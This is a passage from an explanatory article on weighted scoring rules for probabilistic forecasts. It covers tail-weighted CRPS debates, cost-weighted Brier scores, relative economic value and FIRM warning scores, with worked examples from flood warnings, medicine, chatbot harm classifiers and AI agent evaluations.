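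Diks and colleagues reported simulations in which weighted scores seemed to become more powerful as the cut-off moved further into the tail. They compared a true normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. But they kept the expected number of outcomes beyond the cut-off constant, so the total sample grew as the cut-off became more extreme. For example, an expected five outcomes in the most extreme 1% requires 500 observations. Lerch and colleagues ran the unweighted scores on the same samples and found that the logarithmic score was competitive with the weighted ones or better.

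They then designed an experiment that should have favored weighting. It used a normal distribution, a distribution with the same lower half but a heavier upper tail, and an equal mixture of the two. Each test used 100 observations and compared two forecasts, neither of them exactly right. When the normal distribution was true, the mixture was a better forecast than the heavy-tailed distribution, and tests based on the twCRPS favored the mixture more often as the cut-off rose. When the heavy-tailed distribution was true, the mixture was a better forecast than the normal distribution, but as the cut-off rose, the share of tests that favored the mixture fell to zero and more tests wrongly favored the normal forecast.

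The cause is the empty-tail problem from the previous section. If no observation exceeds the cut-off, the forecast with the lightest tail scores best. For an event with a 1% chance, 100 independent observations contain no case about 37% of the time. Lerch and colleagues suspect that the same problem explains the apparent success in the first comparison, since the lighter-tailed forecast happened to be the better one.

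Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations did not cover the situation weighting is meant for. In the design with three distributions, all the forecasts were correct in the lower half, so ignoring that half could not help. A flood office wants to know which forecast is right above the cut-off, even if that forecast is badly wrong below it. The Neyman–Pearson argument doesn't apply to that question, because many different distributions agree above the cut-off. Holzmann and Klar prove that in this setting, if observations are independent, censored likelihood gives the most powerful one-sided test among those based on scores that depend only on the forecast inside the region of interest.

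Their simulations include one forecast that is correct above zero but too heavy-tailed below it, and another that is correct below zero but too heavy-tailed above it. The two are equally wrong over the whole range, and unweighted scores favored the first about as often as chance would. Weighted scores with cut-offs above zero favored it much more often. At very high cut-offs, the version of the likelihood score that only counts outcomes above the cut-off lost power because so few of the 100 observations fell there.

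Holzmann and Klar's results for stock returns were less decisive. They forecast daily returns of Deutsche Bank shares with versions of one volatility model that differed only in the assumed shape of the daily shocks. Over all returns, a symmetric heavy-tailed shape and a skewed one did about equally well under the logarithmic score, with a test statistic of −0.39 (values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level). For losses of more than 1%, the skewed shape did significantly better under censored likelihood (2.38) but not under the twCRPS (1.38). Holzmann and Klar call the symmetric shape "clearly superior" for gains, but none of their statistics for gains reaches 1.96.

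Both sides seem to be right about their own question. Someone who believes that one of the forecasts is close to the truth everywhere should use all the data. Someone who will act only above 30 mm, and whose forecasts have different faults in different places, has a good reason to use a weighted score. Weighting can't make up for a shortage of extreme events, and a weighted score may need more data than the unweighted one to show which forecast is better. Allen adds that when a weighted score does show a difference, it is easier to interpret, since it must come from the outcomes that the evaluator chose to emphasize.

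### How much can any score reveal about the tail?

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, argue that averages of the CRPS, weighted or not, are a poor way to evaluate forecasts of extremes. In one example, the true distribution has a moderately heavy tail, and forecasters overstate or understate both its spread and its heaviness by the same factor. They say that a forecaster who doubles the extremes can't be told apart from one who halves them, because both have an expected CRPS of around 0.7. Their formula actually gives 0.79 and 0.68, against 0.58 for the truth, but very different forecasts can still get the same expected score. By the same formula, if the true 1-in-1,000 value is 10, forecasts that put it at about 4 and about 21 score the same.

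Any single score that penalizes errors in both directions will produce ties like this, and the optimist and the pessimist in the river town tied on the Brier score for much the same reason. Another of their simulations is more troubling. It compared two flawed forecasters, one who always gave the long-run distribution and one who had better information but predicted values 50% too high. Their order under the twCRPS switched when the cut-off passed roughly the 96th percentile. The scores were close, and a forecaster free to set the cut-off after seeing them could pick one that favored their own forecasts.

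Taillardat and colleagues propose turning the whole distribution of a forecaster's CRPS values on extreme days into an index that is zero for the long-run forecast and higher for more informative ones. The index works only for forecasters whose probabilities are already reliable. In their simulation, the forecaster who predicted values 50% too high got the best index and had to be excluded as miscalibrated.

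A theorem in Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, sets a limit for every proper scoring rule. Take the true distribution G and any distribution F with a heavier tail, and mix a tiny share λ of F into G. Far enough out, the mixture has the heavy tail of F, because the tail of G has faded away by comparison. Yet its expected score can be as close to that of the true distribution as one likes. For the twCRPS this follows from the formula for the expected score. The mixture differs from G by λ(F − G) at every threshold, so its expected score exceeds the best possible one by

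λ² ∫ w(z) (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

If the share λ is one in a thousand, the excess is a millionth of what F itself would incur, because it scales with λ² whatever the weight function w.

Asking forecasters directly for a property of the tail doesn't help. Suppose a levee designer wants to know the highest possible crest of a river. The maximum is 5 metres under one distribution and 10 metres under another, and a score favours the correct answer under each. If the river follows the first distribution almost always and the second very rarely, the correct answer is 10 metres. But the expected scores are nearly the same as under the first distribution, so "5 metres" scores better. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function can avoid this problem, either for the maximum or for the indices that statisticians use to describe how quickly a tail thins out.

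These results concern the tail infinitely far out, and few decisions depend on that. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practitioners usually want something less extreme, such as a high quantile (the crest that the river exceeds in 1% of years) or the average loss beyond it. Proper scores exist for both, although the average loss has to be scored together with the quantile. Rare events can still require large samples, a warning that *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats for AI models that predict whole distributions from tabular data. Ten years of daily forecasts contain only three or four days that exceed a 1-in-1,000 level.

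## How does a weighted Brier score represent the costs of errors?

The weights in the previous section apply to a quantity, such as millimetres of rain. A yes-or-no event has no such scale, so a weighted Brier score puts its weights on the probabilities at which users change their decisions. Those probabilities follow from costs. Suppose that a user can pay C to avoid a loss of L, and that the event has probability p. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL > C, that is, when

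p > C/L = c.

The river town mayor's 10% threshold came from this cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the cost model to A. Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings.

Even a user with perfect foresight would pay C each time the event happens, so a forecast's score should count only losses beyond that. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L when acting would have cost C, so it wastes L − C. Dividing both by L gives a loss at threshold c of **c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss**. For the mayor, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, rather than ten, because an evacuation costs money even when the flood comes. The pessimist's 85 false alarms add up to 8.5 and the optimist's 15 misses to 13.5. Multiplying the difference of 5 by the $10 million loss from a flood gives the same $50 million gap as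 before.

The rule also gives the threshold when we know how much worse one error is than the other. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives the example of doctors who think that missing a progressive prostate cancer is seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They should recommend a biopsy when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%.

### The Brier score as an average over users

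This loss shows why the Brier score amounts to weighting all thresholds equally. Imagine a crowd of users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all reading the same forecast p. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act, and each loses 1 − c. If it doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below p has acted for nothing, and each loses c. The average loss is

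∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2 if the event happens, and

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2 if it does not.

Each is half the Brier score. If L(c) is the average loss per case at threshold c, the Brier score is therefore 2∫ L(c) dc. (The main text of the paper by Flores and colleagues leaves out the factor of 2, which its appendix derives. It makes no difference to rankings.)

An evaluator who knows something about the users can replace the even spread with a density w(c):

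BS_w = ∫ L(c) w(c) dc

This integral is the weighted Brier score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits the first study of such integrals to Shuford and coauthors in 1966 and the general version to Mark Schervish. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish proved that his method covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions.

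The score is proper for any w. If the true probability is q, a user who acts expects to lose (1 − q)c and a user who doesn't expects to lose q(1 − c). The difference is c − q, so a report on the wrong side of the threshold c raises the user's expected loss by |c − q|. Reporting q leads every user to the choice with the lower expected loss, so no choice of weights can make another report better. If w is positive almost everywhere, the score is strictly proper.

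Other metrics have implicit weights too. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 5% counts about five times as much as one of 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the difference between these weights and the Brier score's even weights as the reason the two scores can rank forecasts differently. But the logarithmic score weights thresholds of 5% and 95% equally, so it is little use to someone who fears only misses. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) call the weights of the Brier score, the logarithmic score and accuracy "pathological". That seems harsh on the Brier score, because even weights are at least a recognizable way to express ignorance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds no obvious reason to prefer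 one strictly proper score to another, but knowing the users' costs would provide a reason.

### Beta densities

Zhu and colleagues take their weights from the Beta family, in which w(c) is proportional to c^(a−1)(1 − c)^(b−1). Beta(1,1) is flat and gives half the ordinary Brier score. Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) both peak at 12.5%, the threshold in the biopsy example, but Beta(3,15) is narrower. About 95% of its weight lies below 33%, while the same share of Beta(2,8)'s weight lies below 43%. The width can represent differences between patients, since a young patient might want surgery at a 10% risk and an older one only at 20%. It can also represent the evaluator's uncertainty about the costs.

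With these weights, the optimist and the pessimist in the river town no longer tie. Under Beta(2,8), the optimist loses 0.0157 more per day than a forecaster who correctly says 15%, and the pessimist loses 0.0141 more. Under Beta(3,15), the gap widens, with the optimist losing 0.0197 more and the pessimist 0.0157 more. Both densities put more weight on the thresholds where the optimist misleads users than on those where the pessimist does.

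Flores and colleagues object that a Beta density requires experts to state how dispersed the cost ratios are, which they can rarely do. The density's peak also moves if someone expresses the same thresholds as log-odds. Experts can more easily name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.

### One threshold: net benefit and decision curves

If every user has the same cost ratio, all the weight goes on one point and the score is simply L(c). Medical researchers usually report the same information as net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006:

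NB(c) = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × c/(1 − c)

Here n is the number of cases. Net benefit converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cases and subtracts them from the cases caught. It equals π − L(c)/(1 − c), where π is the share of cases in which the event happens, so it ranks models the same way as L(c) at any single threshold. A decision curve plots net benefit against c, usually beside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

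In this example, two classifiers estimate the probability that a request to a chatbot is harmful. The test has 1,000 requests, 300 of them harmful, and the chatbot blocks every request whose estimated probability exceeds the threshold. Loss and net benefit are totals over the 1,000 requests.

| Threshold | Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 220 |
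| 0.5 | B | 90 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| 0.5 | Block everything | 0 | 700 | 350 | −400 |
| 0.05 | A | 20 | 200 | 29 | 269 |
| 0.05 | B | 5 | 350 | 22.25 | 277 |
| 0.05 | Block everything | 0 | 700 | 35 | 263 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A makes fewer errors of both kinds. Its accuracy is 92% against B's 88%, so an accuracy leaderboard would rank it first. At 0.05, B is better. It blocks 150 more harmless requests than A but lets through 15 fewer harmful ones, which is ten extra false alarms for each miss prevented. That is a good trade because a miss at this threshold is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking everything is only slightly worse than using A, which shows how little either classifier adds when misses are weighted so heavily.

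A company might use the same classifier to block weapons recipes at a threshold of 0.05 and rude jokes at 0.5. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) represents this mix of uses by putting a spike of weight at each threshold. With equal weights, A's average loss is 34.5 and B's is 41.1. B does better only if the 0.05 threshold carries more than about 75% of the weight.

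Averages like this depend on the units of loss. L(c) measures everything in units of the avoidable loss, which assumes that a miss does the same damage in every setting and that only the harm from acting varies. Net benefit instead holds the gain from a caught case constant. This effectively divides each loss by 1 − c, so the threshold of 0.5 counts nearly twice as much, relative to 0.05, than it does in L(c). Flores and colleagues prefer the first convention for prostate cancer, because patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A weapons recipe does more damage than a rude joke, so the company should also increase the weight on the lower threshold to reflect the larger loss.

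### Calibration and discrimination

Zhu and colleagues split the weighted score into three parts:

BS_w = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term is the score for giving every case the overall event rate. Discrimination is how much that score improves if the evaluator instead gives each case the true event frequency among cases with the same stated probability. Miscalibration is how much worse the score is with the stated probabilities than with those true frequencies. The weights apply to all three terms, so poor discrimination or calibration counts for more near thresholds that people use.

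Two simulations show this. In the first, two perfectly calibrated models had the same Brier score and the same AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher predicted risk than one without it). With Beta(2,5) weights, which peak at 20%, their weighted Brier scores were 0.073 and 0.096, and the difference came entirely from discrimination. In the second, one model exaggerated risks above 50% and the other understated risks below 50%. Their Brier scores were identical, but with the same Beta weights they scored 0.108 and 0.123, and all of the difference was due to miscalibration.

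On real data, weighting the Brier score made the difference between models clearer but did not change their order. Zhu and colleagues trained four models on records of 3,384 prostate biopsies, adding artificial errors to the diagnoses for three of them. One of these three, which also received a simulated predictor, had the highest AUC (0.78, against 0.76 for the model trained on correct diagnoses) but overstated the risk for many patients. Under Beta(2,8) weights, it scored worse than the correctly trained model (0.096 against 0.088). It also scored worse under the ordinary Brier score, by a narrower margin (0.078 against 0.076). Zhu and colleagues write that the weights for low thresholds gave a different ranking from the uniform weights, but in their results all four models come in the same order under both.

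### Another score with the same name

In 2008 Thomas Gerds and coauthors proposed a "weighted Brier score" that multiplies the squared error by one weight for patients with the disease and another for patients without it. Zhu and colleagues say that these weights don't fit the decision framework and are hard to interpret. More seriously, the weights depend on the outcome, which makes the score improper. If a doctor considers a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm, and so gives sick patients a weight of 7 and healthy patients a weight of 1, the best report for a patient with a 12.5% risk is 50%. With a weight on thresholds instead, the best report stays at 12.5%, and the doctor's judgment about misses enters only when someone decides whether to do a biopsy.

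### A Brier score for a range of thresholds

If experts can name only a lowest threshold a and a highest threshold b, the natural weight is uniform between them and zero elsewhere. Flores and colleagues derive a shortcut for this case. The evaluator moves every forecast below a up to a and every forecast above b down to b, and does the same to the outcomes, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. The average loss over the range is then

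(Brier score of clipped forecasts − Brier score of clipped outcomes) / (2(b − a)).

In the river town, clipping to a range of 5% to 20% leaves the optimist's forecast at 5% and lowers the pessimist's from 25% to 20%. Their Brier scores become 0.1375 and 0.13, and the clipped outcomes have a Brier score of 0.098. The average losses are 0.131 for the optimist and 0.106 for the pessimist, so the pessimist does clearly better. The score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 40% can report 90% without penalty, because no user with a threshold in the range would act differently.

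Flores and colleagues used this weighted Brier score to answer Assel and colleagues, who had criticized the Brier score for averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. They repeated Assel and colleagues' simulation with a million samples. A highly sensitive yes-or-no test had the second-worst Brier score of eight strategies (0.41), but the best score when thresholds were restricted to 5% to 20% (0.12) and the highest net benefit at 5%. The restricted score ranked the strategies in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. However, the repeated simulation is flawed because its "well calibrated" model was evidently not well calibrated. That model had a worse Brier score than the model that understates risk (0.17 against 0.15). A strictly proper score should give the opposite result, as Assel and colleagues had found.

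They also applied the score to breast cancer prevention, where guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the source. They compared two logistic regressions, a standard machine-learning model and a version of it adjusted for a 2% threshold. The adjusted model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But it had the best weighted score for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The other three models had the same weighted score to three significant figures, perhaps because they put nearly every woman on the same side of these thresholds. The reversal therefore depends on one model designed for this range, which a hospital choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected.

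### What if nobody knows the costs?

Most researchers use metrics that don't account for the costs of errors. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The survey found proper scores in fewer than 15% of papers. That may be an undercount, because the list of metric names the model could use did not include the Brier score. The researchers checked only a few papers by hand.

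Accuracy equals 1 − 2L(0.5), so it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues point out, that would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. The argument for accuracy is that it avoids a dispute about the costs of errors. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, grant that it offers "a form of neutrality", but they add that it hides the trade-offs that matter in a clinic. Accuracy is a good choice when the two errors are about equally bad, for instance when a classifier sorts photographs of cats and dogs.

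AUC has a better claim to neutrality because it covers every cut-off, doesn't depend on how common the event is, and works for scores that aren't probabilities. It also ignores miscalibration, which is reasonable if someone will recalibrate the model before using it. David Hand objected in 2009 that, if users choose the best cut-off for their costs, AUC is an average loss whose weights come from the model's own scores. AUC then applies different weights to different models, and those weights are unrelated to what errors cost. Peter Flach and coauthors replied in 2011 that AUC treats all models alike if the cut-off is instead the score of a randomly chosen case.

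*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows how both can be right. AUC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on, and the same share can correspond to different risks under different models. It therefore suits a safety team that will review a fixed number of flagged conversations but doesn't yet know how many. This argument for AUC fails if the team knows the number. In Baranovski's example, a lender ranks ten loan applicants with two models and has money for three loans. The model with the higher AUC (0.80 against 0.72) picks two applicants who repay and one who defaults, while the other model picks three who repay. A chatbot that decides whether to block each request on its own merits has no quota, so the number of requests it blocks should follow from the costs of errors.

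Evaluators also usually know something about the relative costs of errors. Few chatbot operators would consider wrongly blocking a chemistry question worse than providing a usable weapons recipe, and that judgment alone rules out every threshold above 50%. An evaluator can then try several weightings of the remaining thresholds and check whether the models' ranking changes.

But rough weights may not help much. Schneider and colleagues tested weighted metrics on a wind farm that decides whether to sell its power a day ahead and pays penalties if the forecast is wrong. They compared each metric's ranking of forecasting models with the ranking by money earned. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between −0.24 and 0.09 for the conventional metrics and 0.16 for both weighted metrics, but the weighted metrics' values ranged from below zero to about 0.4 over repeated samples. Their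 weights covered a generic family of decisions, while the farm's payoffs varied with the market from one bid to the next.

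## How do weather services score a forecast by its value to users?

A weighted Brier score gives an average loss, but the same loss can be excellent for one kind of weather and poor for another. Weather services therefore often compare what a user spends when following the forecast with what the same user would spend without it, and with what a perfect forecast would allow. The standard measure is relative economic value, which Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF):

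V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect)

Each E is an average expense per day. A user with only climate averages knows the base rate s, the share of days on which the event happens, and either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. A user with a perfect forecast protects only when the event will happen. A value of 1 means that the forecast saves as much as a perfect one, and a negative value means that the user would spend less by ignoring it.

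For a yes-or-no forecast, let H be the share of events that the forecast catches, F the share of days without an event on which it gives a false alarm, and a the cost ratio. Measured in units of the loss, the formula becomes

V = [min(a, s) − Hsa − F(1 − s)a − (1 − H)s] / [min(a, s) − sa].

Suppose that H = 0.8, F = 0.1 and s = 0.05. In 1,000 days there are 50 floods, and the forecast catches 40 and misses 10. It also gives 95 false alarms. If an unprotected user loses $100,000 in a flood, the totals over the 1,000 days are:

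| Cost ratio | Climate averages | Forecast | Perfect forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.00 million (always protect) | $1.135 million | $0.05 million | −0.14 |
| 0.05 | $5.00 million (either) | $1.675 million | $0.25 million | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | $5.00 million (never protect) | $2.35 million | $0.50 million | 0.59 |
| 0.30 | $5.00 million (never protect) | $5.05 million | $1.50 million | −0.01 |

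The same forecast can help some users and leave others worse off than if they ignored it. With a cost ratio of 0.01, following the forecast saves $1,000 on each of the 865 days without a warning but costs $100,000 on each of the 10 missed floods, so this user would do better to protect every day. With a cost ratio of 0.30, the warnings aren't reliable enough to act on, because only 40 of the 135 warnings are followed by a flood. The forecast has positive value for cost ratios between about 0.012 and 0.296.

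A forecast's value is highest, at H − F, when the user's cost ratio equals the base rate. Meteorologists often report H − F as a measure of skill, but Richardson points out in *Predictability and economic value* that it gives only the maximum possible value. In his example, ECMWF's single-run forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with cost ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

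For rain above 20 mm, which fell on 2% of occasions, the ensemble's highest value was about 0.6, but its Brier skill score (the improvement in the Brier score over climate averages) was only 0.06. The skill score, like the Brier score, weights all cost ratios equally, and at most of those ratios users get little value from forecasts of a rare event. The few studies of real decisions that Richardson cites found low cost ratios: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads.

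Which users a weather service considers can also affect which forecast system it should build. In an idealized study, Richardson found little gain in the Brier skill score from running more than 30 to 50 ensemble members. But for an event with a 1% base rate and users concentrated at low cost ratios, the benefits continued up to several hundred members.

Published value curves for probability forecasts tend to be optimistic because they usually show the value each user would get from the best probability threshold, which the evaluator finds after seeing the outcomes. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, object that real users have to choose a threshold beforehand.

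### Risk aversion and several levels of action

Relative economic value assumes that users care only about their average expense. Someone whom a single flood would ruin may reasonably pay for protection more often than would minimize that average. Richardson handles this with utilities. The best outcome, paying nothing, has a utility of 1, and the worst, suffering the full loss, has a utility of 0. If paying the cost C of protection has utility U(C), the user should act when the probability of the event exceeds 1 − U(C). For a user who cares only about average expense, this threshold is the ordinary cost ratio. But if the utility of paying an amount x is √(1 − x/L), where L is the full loss, the mayor's threshold for evacuating falls from 10% to about 5%.

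Laugesen and colleagues go further with a measure called relative utility value. The evaluator specifies how damage grows with the size of the event, how much damage a given amount of spending prevents and how risk-averse the user is. For each forecast, the method finds the amount of spending that maximizes expected utility. The evaluator compares the results with those of a baseline forecast and of perfect information, as before. The measure equals relative economic value when there are two actions, fixed costs, no risk aversion and a baseline of climate averages.

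They tried it on river-flow forecasts up to 30 days ahead in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin. Forecasts were typically worth more to risk-averse users, although the effect depended on the decision and the size of the potential damage. For users with relatively expensive protection, treating a decision with many levels as a yes-or-no choice gave a misleading value for forecasts more than a week ahead. The method needs more inputs than relative economic value and is harder to implement, as Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged when they released code for it in *Software library to quantify the value of forecasts for decision-making*.

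### From a warning policy to a table of penalties

A public warning has to serve many users, so the weather service sets a single warning policy. The score should reward forecasters for following that policy, but many older scores don't. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, give an example from their own employer, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Its annual targets for fire weather were to catch at least 70% of events and keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. If forecasters are comfortably meeting the first target late in the year but missing the second, their best strategy is to warn only when they are almost certain. The Gerrity score, a popular alternative, has the opposite problem because it rewards forecasters for issuing a yes-or-no warning whenever the probability of an event exceeds its base rate.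 If the event happens on fewer than 1% of days, a 1% chance is enough.

Their replacement, the fixed risk multicategorical (FIRM) score, derives its penalties from three policy choices. For rainfall warnings in New South Wales, the steps are:

1. Set the categories. Rain above 50 mm is "heavy" and above 100 mm "very heavy".
2. Decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If it is three times as bad, a miss costs 0.75 and a false alarm 0.25, and forecasters should warn when the probability exceeds 25%.
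3. Decide how much each boundary matters. Here the 50 mm boundary has a weight of 1 and the 100 mm boundary a weight of 4.

The penalty for a forecast is the sum over every boundary that lies between the forecast and the outcome:

| Forecast | No heavy rain observed | Heavy | Very heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster who gives no warning before very heavy rain misses both boundaries and receives 0.75 × (1 + 4) = 3.75. Whatever the boundary weights, forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the highest category that the rain has more than a 25% chance of reaching.

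Taggart and colleagues used this rule to turn 78,713 one-day forecasts from each of two systems into warnings. An automated system chose the wrong category 566 times, and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit, did so 819 times. On accuracy, the automated system would win easily. But it missed more heavy rain, and with the penalties above the totals come to 555 and 567, a difference that was not statistically significant. Misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official one. (On temperature extremes, meteorologists beat automated guidance under a threshold-weighted score, according to Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*.)

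The FIRM score uses the same ratio of misses to false alarms at every level. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, remove this restriction for services that set warning levels with a risk matrix, a grid of severity against certainty. The UK Met Office has used such matrices for over a decade but does not verify the resulting warnings objectively. In Taggart and Wilke's example, a town consults its residents about three river heights. At 3 metres a causeway floods, at 4 metres the primary school closes, and at 6 metres a levee fails and cuts off a third of the town. The residents' answers determine the penalties:

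| River height | Miss : false alarm | Warn at | Importance | False-alarm penalty | Miss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m (yellow) | 1:1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 m (orange) | 3:1 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 m (red) | 4:1 | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The weighted Brier score at a threshold c gives a penalty of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, and here each penalty is multiplied by the importance. Suppose a forecaster gives chances of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three heights. The first two exceed their thresholds, so the town gets an orange warning. If the river peaks at 3.5 metres, the penalty is 0.75 for the false alarm at 4 metres. If it reaches 6.5 metres, the penalty is 8 for the missed red warning.

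The heights have to be cumulative, so that "above 3 metres" includes "above 6 metres". If the bands were separate and the warning threshold were 10%, a forecast of 9% for each of three bands would produce no warning despite a total risk of 27%, while a forecast of 11% for the lowest band alone would produce one.

Taggart and Wilke tested the score on a million simulated days of heat forecasts. A forecaster who followed the policy scored 0.0333. With the same information, a forecaster who warned too readily scored slightly worse (0.0350), as did one who warned too reluctantly (0.0352). A forecaster who followed the policy but had poorer information scored 0.0984, so good information mattered much more here than following the policy exactly.

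They also scored real rainfall forecasts for one day of Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. ECMWF's ensemble scored better than the Australian one when every decision point counted equally, but the Australian ensemble scored better when only the boundary between no warning and a yellow warning counted. One day is too little data to tell which system is better, but the reversal shows why Taggart and Wilke want weather services to set the weights before the evaluation and tell forecasters what they are.

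### What Australia's weather service found

The Bureau of Meteorology's heatwave warnings did poorly on the FIRM score. Loveday and Carroll (2024) scored four seasons of forecasts for 90 districts in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*. The Bureau's policy treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, so it warns when the probability exceeds 50%. Loveday and Carroll weighted the decision whether to warn twice as heavily as the choice between "severe" and "extreme".

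Forecasts made up to two days ahead beat a policy of never warning, but those made three days ahead did not, although the Bureau issues warnings that early. The shortest forecasts were easier to make because the heat index covers three days and some of those days had already passed. At lead times of one day or more, most of the penalty came from forecasting too many heatwaves. Of the district heatwaves forecast two days ahead, 42% were no longer forecast by the final day. Between the two-day and one-day forecasts, the Bureau dropped 829 heatwaves and added only 160. A likely cause is that the Bureau calibrated its temperature forecasts against one set of temperature maps and calculated observed heatwaves from another.

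Loveday and Carroll then used three seasons to estimate a correction and tested it on the fourth. At every range except six days, the corrected forecasts scored better than never issuing a warning. Even the corrected six-day forecasts scored better than the original two-day ones.

The comparison with never warning depends on the 50% policy. Never warning produces only misses, so if a missed heatwave were much worse than a false alarm, the original warnings would compare better with it. Loveday and Carroll leave open whether health data would support a different threshold.

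### Limits of the cost-loss model

The basic model assumes a fixed cost, a fixed loss and two possible actions. But real losses can build on each other, for example when a second storm hits a city that is already damaged. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares ECMWF's physics-based and data-driven forecasts for cities and finds that assumptions about such losses often lead to substantially different conclusions than meteorological skill alone would suggest.

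Users also rarely know their own costs, and weather services know even less about them. Richardson suggests asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so they don't have to put a price on anything. This is feasible for an airline or a city government, but a public warning reaches people with very different costs. A service can still publish the forecast's value for a range of cost ratios and let users look up the value for their own.

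Value also depends on whether people act on the forecast. In the flood example, the forecast had a value of 0.70 for users with a cost ratio of 0.05. If half of them follow it and the other half rely on climate averages, the average value is 0.35. A less accurate forecast with a value of 0.5 would do more good if everyone followed it.

The scores treat each day separately, so a false alarm receives the same penalty whether it is the first or the fifth in a row, even though repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggesting that this loss of trust is moderate, and that including well-explained probabilities in the forecast has a stronger, positive effect. The response is hard to measure directly because an effective heat warning prevents some of the illness that would have shown it was needed.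 Loveday and Carroll therefore checked the warnings against observed temperatures, which people's reactions can't change, but their scores don't measure how much harm the warnings prevented.

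## When can a change of weights change a ranking?

Every score described so far uses weights to represent a judgment about stakes. New weights reverse the order of two models only if the trailing model does better where the new weights are large, by enough to outweigh the leader's advantage elsewhere.

To put this exactly, suppose that higher scores are better. Let d be the leader's score minus the other model's score on an item, and let w be the item's weight. The plain lead is the average of d, and the weighted lead is the average of wd divided by the average of w. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

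weighted lead = plain lead + Cov(w, d) / mean(w).

The covariance is the correlation r between the weights and the differences, multiplied by both standard deviations. The last term therefore equals r × CV × s, where s is the standard deviation of d and CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The order reverses only if r is negative and |r| × CV × s exceeds the plain lead.

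For example, two AI agents attempt 300 tasks, and an evaluator weights each task by how much harm a failure would do:

| Severity (100 tasks each) | Weight | A passes | B passes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Moderate | 8 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Severe | 24 | 60 | 66 | −6 |
| Plain total | | 230 | 224 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 2,170 | 2,288 | −118 |

A leads by 2 percentage points on the plain average and trails by 3.6 on the weighted one. The weights have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 9.6, so CV is about 0.88. If the agents get different results on 60 of the 300 tasks, s is about 0.45. A correlation of −0.05 is then enough to reverse a two-point lead, and here the correlation is −0.14. Reversing a ten-point lead would take a correlation of about −0.26.

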